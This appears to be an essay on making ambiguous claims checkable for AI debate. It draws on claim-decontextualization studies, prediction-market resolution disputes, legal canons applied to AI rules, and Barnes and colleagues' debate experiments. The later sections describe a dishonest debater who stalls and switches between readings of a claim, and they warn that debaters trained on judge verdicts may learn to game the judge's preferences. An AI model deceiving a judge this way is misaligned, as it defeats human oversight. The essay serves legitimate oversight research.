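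Rhodes argues that these contradictions are model failures, not signs of ambiguity, because models faced with real ambiguity would hedge. But the instructions forbade hedging, and two people who read "between 5 and 10" differently would also contradict each other confidently if they could answer only "true" or "false".

A better argument is that the models answered inconsistently. When Rhodes changed the wording but not the meaning, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the undisputed ones. Claude Opus did so on 33% and 5%, while Llama's answers were no less stable on the disputed conditions than on the rest. A label that changes with trivial rewording is unreliable, but people also waver over borderline cases, and Rhodes accepts that some of the conditions have no correct label. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of regulatory conditions are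 ambiguous.

The fact that a fixed procedure can settle a claim also doesn't show that the claim has a single answer, which is what a debate needs. A procedure can settle the claim about primes between 5 and 10 whether or not "between" includes 5, but the two readings give different answers.

The study shows that neither one model's classification nor a vote among models is enough to exempt a claim from checking. All four models classified 41 of the agent's rules as checkable, but 7 of these needed judgment. One rule forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Somebody has to decide what counts as explicit consent, even though the field name makes the rule look like a database lookup.

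Longer instructions made the models agree more but did not make them reliably right. When Rhodes added a decision procedure, boundary rules and eight worked examples, the models agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them. They were right on 58% of these, while always answering "checkable" would have been right on 75%. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models newly agreed on a somewhat different set of conditions and were right on 76% of them. These percentages are rough because an AI model supplied the reference labels for these texts.

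### Putting back the missing context

Rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone is called decontextualization, and it is hard to know how much to add. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an AI-written biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which says "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a fact-checker could find a page about someone else with that name and mark the claim as true. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF identifies her unambiguously, but the checker then has to confirm her birthday and club as well as the medal.

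Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for a good rewrite, which they call a molecular fact. It has to be decontextual: read on its own, it must mean what the original claim meant in its setting. It also has to be minimal. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of rewrites that stand alone, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite $m$, the best choice is

$$\arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|.$$

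The details added to a claim should be those found in the largest number of supporting documents. By this standard, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than the version with her birthday, because few pages about her will mention the date.

Their method has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the claim's main subject and uses its stored knowledge to check whether several people or places share that name. If they do, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. In the second stage, it uses the original text to rewrite the claim with that detail.

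They tested this on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a document about the right person. They also had people inspect 25 rewrites from each method. "SAFE" refers to the rewriting step of an earlier fact-checking system.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Average words | Minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
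|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 68.7% | 7.6 | | | |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 | 4 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| SAFE | 73.4% | 9.9 | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 15.0 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

All three methods helped, but none solved the problem. Molecular facts had the best balance, but about half of them were still ambiguous or overloaded. The simple prompt produced the most correct verdicts, partly by adding unnecessary information.

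Any detail added to a claim can be false or unsupported. One claim, "The album was released in 2018", became a claim about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". A source that confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the whole claim. In a test on 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7% of SAFE's rewrites and 9.6% of the simple prompt's. These rates are low, but a dishonest opponent would look for such details to attack.

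Counting documents works better for a fact-checker who searches the web than for a debate. A debater may have one excellent source, and then it doesn't matter how many others use the same description. The closest equivalent for a leaf claim is probably to add as few details as possible that the other side could dispute.

### Choosing a reading, or sending the claim back

Gunjal and Durrett's method assumes that the ambiguity can be resolved. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe Claimify, a tool that sometimes leaves an ambiguity unresolved. Given a question and an AI-written answer, it uses GPT-4o to process the answer sentence by sentence in three stages.

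Claimify's selection stage removes whatever nobody could verify. In a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it cuts "mind blowing" and keeps the 600. The disambiguation stage then looks for unclear references, such as "next year", and for grammar that allows several interpretations. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the text says that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably agree that each did one, so Claimify rewrites the sentence that way. If the text only calls both companies environmental pioneers, Claimify marks the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops all of it, including any parts that were clear. The model makes this decision three times,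 and Claimify keeps the sentence if it passes at least twice.

The decomposition stage splits the surviving sentences into claims and puts inferred content in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". In a debate, the brackets would let the opponent see which words the rewriter had added and object to those alone.

Metropolitansky and Larson also have a good test for missing context. They ask a model to add all the context it can to a claim, search for evidence on the short and long versions separately, and compare the verdicts. Suppose John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search may find that he opposes them in healthcare, which shows that the claim was missing context. "The court" in a sentence about halting the 2000 Florida recount looks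 incomplete, but everyone who searches will find the right court. The test is similar to asking whether a claim gets the same verdict on every reading, but because it uses actual searches, it can reveal missing context that nobody would notice by reading the claim.

Claimify and three other tools extracted claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The source text supported 99% of Claimify's claims. When the claims were checked with Google search, adding context reversed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, compared with 11.9% to 13.0% for the other tools. For another 7.9% of Claimify's claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the original claim didn't support the one with added context. So even a careful tool leaves out decisive context fairly often.

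None of these results measure how well Claimify detects ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson leave that for future work, and they excluded the sentences Claimify had dropped from their main comparison of the tools' coverage. This exclusion and a separate filter for fragments and similar text removed 9% of the sentences, so Claimify can't have judged more than 9% unresolvable.

A fact-checker can drop an ambiguous sentence, but a debate judge can't drop the claim that decides the debate. The judge can instead ask the debater who made the claim which reading they meant. If the debater won't say, the judge can list the readings and give a verdict on each.

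### When splitting makes things worse

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove the words that show which reading is right, so it is safer to choose a reading first. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies." The full sentence makes clear which Miller and which sense of "architect" are meant. If a tool extracts only "Miller has been described as an architect", it may then find a page about a John Miller who designs buildings and mark the claim "supported" on evidence about the wrong man and the wrong sense of the word.

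Splitting can also break the link between two facts. One sentence in their data says that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells. One set of claims extracted from it includes the claims that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected genes, and that it targets affected cells. Each is easier to check than the original sentence, but none says that delivering the corrected genes is how the therapy aims to treat the disease. A judge could therefore accept all three without settling a dispute about whether the corrected genes are what treats the disease.

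There is also no natural place to stop splitting a claim. "California has implemented a plastic bag ban" contains "California has implemented a ban", which contains "California exists". The four extractors produced between 7,475 and 29,036 claims from the same 6,490 sentences, using the same AI model. Part of the gap arises because some tools skip sentences they classify as unverifiable. But even in the sentences from which they did extract claims, the averages ranged from 2.9 to 4.6 claims per sentence.

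*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares how well an automatic checker performs after different kinds of splitting. The checker's score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.

| Splitting method | Average number of parts | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |
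| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

The method in the middle did best, but the methods differ in their models and training, so the number of parts is only one possible reason for its success. The instructions that Magomere and colleagues give their model may matter as much. Before splitting a sentence, the model must make it self-contained or declare that it can't. It must then list the relationships that the parts must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison, negation and who said what. A debater could follow the same rule by stating a causal relationship as a separate claim, such as "the corrected genes are what treats the disease".

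### Why structured descriptions may not be enough

The standard way for doctors to make a medical question precise is to name the patients, the treatment and the outcome. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, tested whether this makes everyday health claims checkable. They took claims from Reddit posts and gave five clinical experts the full post, a structured description and ten summaries of clinical trials. The experts judged how relevant each trial was, then whether the evidence supported the claim.

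In the final round, all five experts judged the same five claims. Their kappa for the overall verdicts was only 0.12, but kappa tends to be low when one answer is very common. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were that none of the trials were relevant, and all five experts gave that verdict on three of the claims. Much of the problem was therefore a lack of evidence, which rewording the claims cannot fix.

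The judgments about individual trials are more informative. The experts agreed fairly well on whether a trial covered the right treatment (0.71), less well on whether it covered the right patients (0.42), and poorly on whether it measured the right outcome (0.20). People who post on Reddit usually know which treatment they want but may be vague about what it should do.

One person with ADHD wrote that herbs "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". The structured description gave the outcome as "regulating the menstrual cycle", which repeats the unclear word. Some experts took it to mean reducing symptoms, and others skipping periods. Another post said that pineapple juice is good for sinus issues, and the experts couldn't tell whether this meant within hours or over months. Only the people who wrote the posts could have answered these questions.

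A false premise causes a different problem. The person with ADHD wanted to regulate their cycle because their medication seemed to stop working for ten days each month. The experts thought it was a mistake to blame the cycle, but disagreed about whether a verdict on the herbs should reflect this. Suppose somebody rewrites the claim to be about "reducing menstrual symptoms" and finds that a herb reduces them. The new claim is true, but it doesn't help with the medication, and it may leave the person more convinced of the mistaken premise. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a checker should talk with the person who made the claim instead of issuing a verdict.

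A false premise is easier to deal with in a debate if the opponent can challenge it separately. "The cycle affects how well the medication works" should therefore be its own claim, so that nobody has to decide whether an error in it counts against the claim about the herbs.

### From seven words to thirty

Suppose Alice is advising a man with chronic sinusitis, an inflammation of the sinuses that lasts for months. She says he should drink pineapple juice because it is good for sinus issues. Bob disagrees, and this becomes the leaf claim. Alice has an (invented) trial in which some patients drank juice, others drank water, and all of them rated their congestion from 0 to 10. She might rewrite the claim like this:

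| Version | Words | What it no longer says |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple juice is good for sinus issues. | 7 | |
| Pineapple juice relieves nasal congestion in adults with chronic sinusitis. | 10 | Anything about children, other sinus problems, or other benefits and harms |
| Drinking 250 ml of pineapple juice daily relieves nasal congestion within a week in adults with chronic sinusitis. | 18 | Anything about other amounts or slower effects |
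| In the quoted trial, adults with chronic sinusitis who drank 250 ml of pineapple juice daily had a lower average congestion score on day seven than those who drank water. | 30 | That the juice caused the difference, that the difference is big enough to notice, or that it would help anyone outside the trial |

The judge can now check the trial's results, which show an average of 4.1 for juice and 5.0 for water, and rule that the claim is true. The rewrite added 23 words, which count against any limit on how much the judge can read.

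The longer claim also gives Alice's advice less support. To get from it to her advice, she needs to show that the juice caused the difference, that a patient would notice 0.9 points, that this man is similar to the people in the trial, and that the sugar doesn't outweigh the benefit. The word "good" implied all of this, and Bob could reasonably challenge any of it. If the rules let Alice win the whole debate because the thirty-word claim is true, the rewriting has helped her avoid the real dispute. She should have to state the other claims alongside it, so that Bob can choose which to challenge.

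Some of those claims will be harder to make precise. For example, "A patient would notice the difference" is vague, and no table in the trial will settle it unless the researchers asked patients whether they noticed a difference.

### Whether definitions ever come to an end

Bob might object that the new claim is no clearer than the old one. "Average" could mean the mean or the median. If Alice writes "mean", Bob can ask whether it includes people who left the trial early. If she says it leaves out anyone who missed two visits, he can ask whether a phone call counts as a visit. Every definition uses more words, and Bob can ask about those too.

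Bob is right that Alice will never reach a sentence with only one conceivable reading, because there can be too many readings to remove one by one. Liu and colleagues mention an analysis of parsed sentences in which 5% had at least 650,000 possible interpretations each, just from the ways words like "every" and "some" can combine.

But a determinate claim needs only a single verdict, not a single reading, so Alice can stop defining words once the reasonable readings that remain agree:

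| Reading of "average congestion score" | Juice | Water | "Lower with juice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone | 4.1 | 5.0 | True |
| Median, everyone | 4 | 5 | True |
| Mean, without people who left early | 4.3 | 4.9 | True |

Bob's questions about the average are fair, but the answers make no difference here, so the judge can ignore them.

Tang and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of a clarification. A clarification $c$ has to have exactly one correct answer, $y_c$, and this must also be a valid answer to the original question. Two clarifications count as equivalent if they have the same answer:

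$$c \sim c' \iff y_c = y_{c'}$$

$c$ may have more than one reading. Tang and colleagues prove that these groups of equivalent clarifications match the valid answers one to one, provided that each valid answer has at least one clarification. A true-or-false claim has at most two possible answers, so its clarifications, however many there are, fall into at most two groups. Alice and Bob have to keep clarifying the claim only while both groups have members.

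This answers the regress objection when the result isn't too close to the line between true and false. But if the means were 4.98 and 5.00 and the medians were both 5, the claim would be true for the mean and false for the median, and Alice would have to say which she meant. The closer the result is to that line, the more definitions she needs. With a vague word like "noticeable", the reasonable readings may never all give the same answer unless she picks a cut-off.

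The reply also depends on someone having thought of the readings that matter. A model that lacks the concept of a median won't check that reading, and Bob may not know about medians either.

Finally, as with John's trip to the bank, a leaf that is true on every reading may not support the next step. Suppose Alice then argues that the typical patient who drank juice was less congested than the typical one who drank water. A lower median supports this, but the mean might be lower only because a few people improved enormously, so Bob should ask which one she used.

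## Fixing the criteria before the dispute

Alice and Bob rewrote their claim about pineapple juice in the middle of an argument, when each could see which reading would help their side. It may be easier to agree on criteria before anyone knows which reading will help them. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, do this on a large scale. The platform publishes criteria for each question before betting starts. Anyone about to lose money has a strong reason to look for gaps in those criteria.

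Disputes are rare when a number or an official result decides the question, and more common when somebody has to interpret a word or a news report. Better drafting probably helps, but nobody can foresee every case, so markets, like courts, also need someone with the power to make a final decision.

### How a market reaches an answer

A market on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction market platforms, consists of a yes-or-no question and resolution rules that define what counts as a yes. People buy Yes and No shares from each other. A share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses.

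After the event, someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. The answer becomes final unless someone else puts up an equal bond to challenge it. A first challenge usually restarts the process. A second challenge sends the question to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to the tokens they commit. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* explains that the votes stay secret until the poll closes and that anyone who voted with the minority pays a penalty. The aim is to discourage votes for obvious untruths.

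But the penalty depends on how other people vote, not on the facts. A voter who thinks the answer is no but expects most others to say yes will save money by saying yes.

### How rare disputes are

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) reports that traders formally challenged the proposed answer in only 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. Disputed markets tend to be large, and these made up 5.8% of all the money traded in the sample. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset and counts 4,334 disputes against more than 2.1 million proposed answers, about 0.2%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a higher figure for UMA, about 1.5% of proposals.

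Many disputes are about timing rather than what a question means. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

The rate also depends on what the rules name as the source of the answer:

| Source that settles the market | Markets | Disputed |
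|---|---|---|
| Automatic price feed | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure rests on only 18 disputes, but it is plausible that people argue less when they can look up the answer. A debater could apply this by naming the document that will settle a claim before anyone has read it.

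Criteria that name a source can fail if the source is unreliable. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) describes a bet on whether DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules relied on the figure shown by one tracking website. The site did show large savings, but Polymarket decided the site was unreliable and refunded people's losses. The website's figure was easy to check but was a poor measure of what the office had cut.

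We can't apply the 0.31% to debates, because most markets end without anyone wanting to contest the answer, whereas two debaters have already chosen to dispute a leaf claim. The three cases below are therefore not typical of markets, but they may be a better guide to leaf claims.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

In 2025, people traded about $240 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would be "photographed or videotaped" in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The rules specified the person, the dates and the kind of evidence, but they didn't define "suit".

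Public photographs from a NATO summit on 24 June showed Zelenskyy in a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers that seemed to match the jacket. The BBC, the *New York Post* and an official Polymarket account called the outfit a suit. Opponents replied that the jacket had an unusual cut and that Zelenskyy wore no tie. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, a menswear expert said the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but most people wouldn't think of it as one.

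The criteria also left people arguing about whose usage counted. One member of the UMA community told others that the question was whether the media believed it was a suit. On that reading, enough headlines calling it a suit would have settled the dispute.

UMA's voters decided on "no." More than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the period in the question was over. By then nobody could learn anything more about what Zelenskyy had worn, so these traders were presumably betting on how others would read the word "suit." Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulation. UMA's co-founder denied it, and The Defiant found no proof of it. The ambiguity of "suit" is enough to explain the dispute.

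### Whether the Iran deal was permanent

A year later, Polymarket asked whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal", with separate bets for different deadlines. By 15 June 2026, people had traded more than $345 million on the question, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

These criteria were much more detailed than the ones for the suit. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the agreement had to say outright that fighting between the two countries had ended or would "permanently cease", or clearly signal a lasting end to it. Explicitly temporary agreements didn't count. Both governments also had to sign the deal or confirm it publicly by the deadline.

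In mid-June, the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the text declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but also committed them to negotiating a final agreement within 60 days. Whoever wrote the rules had considered permanent and temporary deals, but apparently not a document with features of both.

The bet with the 15 June deadline also had a problem with evidence. Critics said nobody formally signed the memorandum until 17 June. Supporters pointed to President Trump's announcement on 14 June that the deal was complete, and to a confirmation by Iran's Supreme National Security Council. A later deadline would have avoided this problem, but critics and supporters would still have disagreed about "permanent".

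Yes won the vote. One losing trader calculated that seven token holders had cast 50.3% of the votes, all for yes, and that at least three accounts had both bet on yes and voted for it. Such conflicts of interest are common. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which The Defiant (2026) summarises, found that in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

Still, the seven probably didn't change the outcome, because The Block reported while the vote was open that more than 99% of the voting power backed yes. But this near-unanimity is weak evidence that "permanent" was clear, because the voting rules punish dissent.

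### Whether Cardi B performed

In February 2026, people traded about $57 million in markets on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket settled on yes because a live appearance was enough under its rules.

Its rival Kalshi, which settles its own markets, had already specified in its rulebook that "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" was not a performance. That definition removed most of the doubt about the word "perform", but Kalshi still had to determine from the evidence whether Cardi B had sung. It couldn't tell, so it used a clause that lets it settle unclear cases as it sees fit. It paid 74 cents for each No share and 26 cents for each Yes share, the last prices at which they had traded.

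The two platforms had different rules, so they didn't necessarily contradict each other. Kalshi had no token vote, so voters' incentives can't explain the trouble there. One trader who had backed yes still complained to the US regulator and asked for about $3,700.

### Why written criteria run out

The evidence is mixed on whether careless drafting causes such disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked them to predict which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording.

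The test doesn't show that the wording was sound, though. A vague word causes no trouble until something happens that it doesn't clearly cover. If Zelenskyy had worn military fatigues all June, nobody would have cared how the rules defined a suit. The models were given the rules but not the events, so they couldn't identify which vague words would matter.

Mahrous and Di Pietro compared disputed markets with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same period and with the same type of source, and found that disputes were linked to how the rules were written. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets whose rules mentioned any special case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds, probably because people add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with these clauses, those that covered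 more cases had fewer disputes. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that anticipating special cases helps prevent some disputes.

In the 1940s, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition can anticipate every case, because of what he called open texture. A more exact rule can settle the borderline cases of a vague word such as "tall", but we may not know whether even a word that seems exact applies to something nobody had imagined. His example was an animal that looked just like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. We have never had to decide whether such an animal is a cat.

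The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. Suppose a rule says that nobody may take a vehicle into the park. It obviously forbids ordinary cars, but it's unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. The council could add a list of banned vehicles, but cases the list didn't anticipate, such as delivery robots, will still come up. Hart thought that in such cases a judge has to make a choice that the rule doesn't dictate.

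Kalshi's rule was clear about silent dancers, but not about someone who might have been singing too quietly to hear. Another Polymarket dispute concerned the company Strategy, which sold some bitcoin before a deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. Traders disagreed about whether the sale counted, and UMA's voters decided that it did not.

### What lawyers do when the rules run out

Courts can't refuse to decide a case just because it surprises them, so lawyers have developed ways of limiting the judge's choice. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes several.

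Courts follow precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar cases. People who said Zelenskyy hadn't worn a suit argued from precedent too, because UMA's voters had already ruled that a similar outfit from May wasn't one. Precedent makes answers more predictable, but it doesn't show that the first ruling was right, and people can always argue about whether the new jacket is similar enough to the old one.

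Another is a set of canons, or standard principles for reading legal texts. Judges follow some canons by keeping closely to the words and others by considering the rule's purpose. A judge who kept to the words might have accepted the Iran memorandum because it contained the word "permanent", while one who considered the purpose might have asked whether a deal that left Iran's nuclear programme for later was the kind of peace people were betting on. The canons therefore make rulings more consistent only if somebody decides in advance which ones apply.

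Legislatures and agencies can also clarify a rule after adopting it, and Polymarket's creators do too. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found 1,549 clarifications in a dataset of 185,550 questions. Most came after the system had registered its request for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. So "fixed in advance" can mean fixed before anyone proposes an answer rather than before the betting starts.

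Finally, a legal system names a body, such as a supreme court, whose decision ends the dispute. Kalshi's discretion clause gives the platform this role. Steptoe advises platforms to keep such powers narrow and, before any dispute arises, to define key terms, rank the sources of evidence and test the rules on awkward cases.

### Legal remedies for rules given to AI

He and colleagues tested two of these remedies on written rules for AI systems. They adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude, including one requiring responses to "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five other AI models then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

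For the first remedy, He and colleagues took five of the most divisive rules and told all the models to follow the same canon, trying twelve canons in turn. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models had no canon to follow. Many canons reduced disagreement over a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

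The second remedy was to reword the rule. Here one model played twelve interpreters, each following a different canon, while another model rewrote the rule to make them agree. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, as Riedler and colleagues did for captions and photographs:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y),$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who give the verdict $y$. An even split between two verdicts gives 1, and one dissenter among twelve gives 0.41. The table shows averages over 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting.

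| What the rule asked of a response | What the reworded rule asks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy and property | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
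| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

On average, rewording removed about 87% of the disagreement on these five rules. The first row suggests how some of this reduction may have happened. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, so a strict interpreter could say it breaks the original rule, while a relaxed one could say it complies. Both can agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture. The new rule is clearer partly because it requires less, much as Alice's thirty-word claim about juice was easier to judge but supported her advice less.

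Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. nevertheless accept that rewording can shift a rule's meaning, and that agreement among interpreters doesn't guarantee that they have understood what its author intended. All the interpreters were AI models, and the rewording test used a single model in twelve roles, so twelve people might be harder to bring to agreement.

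### Determinate answers and final answers

Good criteria can make an answer determinate, so that the facts settle it whoever does the checking. Naming an authority makes the answer final, because the rules let nobody else change it. Nechepurenko similarly defines finality on Polymarket as a state in which nobody can overturn the answer through the ordinary challenge process, and adds that finality is not a claim about truth.

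A final answer can still be wrong. In March 2025, a Polymarket market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Anyone could check that no qualifying agreement existed, but UMA's voters said yes and the market paid out. The vote was the problem, since the criteria and the evidence were good enough. The suit market also has a final answer, but that answer is much harder to call right or wrong, because a careful person could have defended either yes or no.

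The difference matters to anyone who wants to punish bad decisions. Liu, Yang and colleagues propose a second review that could take money from people who voted for a false answer. They point out that it wouldn't work for ambiguous markets, because those markets have no correct answer.

It also affects how we should interpret tests of AI judges. When Wen and colleagues let models search the web, the best one matched UMA's final ruling in 232 of 259 disputed markets, about 90%. This suggests that an outsider can work out, or at least predict, the answer to most disputed questions. But a model could match the ruling on the mineral deal only by getting the facts wrong.

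In a debate, the judge's verdict on a leaf claim is final. A developer who trains the debaters on these verdicts rewards them in the same way whether the facts settled the claim or the judge had to choose. If judges often have to choose, the debaters will learn to predict which definitions the judge prefers, much as the late bettors on Zelenskyy's suit had to predict which definition the voters would prefer. Criteria fixed in advance make the choice less arbitrary and help both sides anticipate it. But the choice still isn't evidence about the original question, so the judge should at least record when the criteria didn't settle the claim.

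## Holding debaters to one meaning

Criteria fixed in advance cover only the words someone expected to matter. Many words that decide a debate first appear partway through, and the debater who wrote them can wait for the opponent's attack before saying what those words mean. The most developed remedy, from experiments Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has no information about which attack is coming.

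### Physics questions for judges who don't know physics

Barnes and colleagues compare supervising an AI system to hiring a physicist. Someone who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. They wanted rules that would better reward honesty, and they tested them on people first. If a set of rules can't make human experts behave honestly, it will probably also fail with AI systems that know far more than the judge.

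The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) Barnes and colleagues chose physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to judges, a problem that debates between very capable AI systems will have to overcome. They had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read, as Michael and colleagues did later.

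One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They had originally planned to check whether judges did better than with no argument or a single explanation, but dropped that plan because they wanted dishonesty to be at a clear disadvantage, not just to lose slightly more often. They repeatedly ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side had won, and changed the rules.

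### Why free debates failed

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Crowdworkers made poor judges because they rushed. But the debates didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters.

The main problem was that the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of its argument. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then added a question of its own. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered.

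A dishonest debater could also win by breaking the question down in a misleading way and filling in the details with claims that were each true. The honest debater then had to criticise that breakdown instead of presenting its own.

Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that a better reader wouldn't have solved this. A layperson who hears two physicists each allege a flaw in the other's argument can't tell which allegation to examine, but the physicists can, so the rules should use their knowledge.

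Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced the structured rounds used in the prime-number debate. Both sides write at the same time, and each makes its own case in two to four claims before attacking the other's. To make the test harder, the experimenters let the dishonest side choose which disputed objection the next round would be about.

These rules made it harder to change the subject but easier to change the meaning of a word. A debater had only 250 characters for a claim and all its support, too few to describe an unfamiliar concept precisely. Each new round also moved the judge's attention to a small piece of the argument, away from the other places where the same word appeared.

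### Two readings of one claim

Suppose the dishonest side argues for a false conclusion, Y, by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X can reasonably be read as X1, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false.

| The honest side challenges | The dishonest side says it meant | Why the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| "X is true" | X1 | X1 is true |
| "X implies Y" | X2 | X2 does imply Y |

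Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. A judge who sees only one of the two defences will find nothing wrong with it.

No single reading can make both steps true. If some reading $r$ did, then $X_r$ would be true and would imply Y, so Y would be true as well. Since Y is false,

$$\text{for every reading } r, \quad X_r \text{ is false or } X_r \text{ does not imply } Y.$$

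If the dishonest side has to keep to a single reading of X, whichever one it chooses, at least one of its steps is wrong. The honest side therefore doesn't need to show that one reading is the natural one, or to find a wording that nobody could misunderstand.

The prime-number debate is a simple case. The dishonest side says there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10. Here X is "There are two primes between 5 and 10", and Y is the total of five.

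| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes? | Does the total of five follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |
| Leaves out 5 | No, only 7 | Yes, 3 + 2 = 5 |

When asked, the dishonest side chose to leave out 5, so the honest side attacked the count. If the dishonest side had chosen to include 5, the honest side would have accepted the count and attacked the addition.

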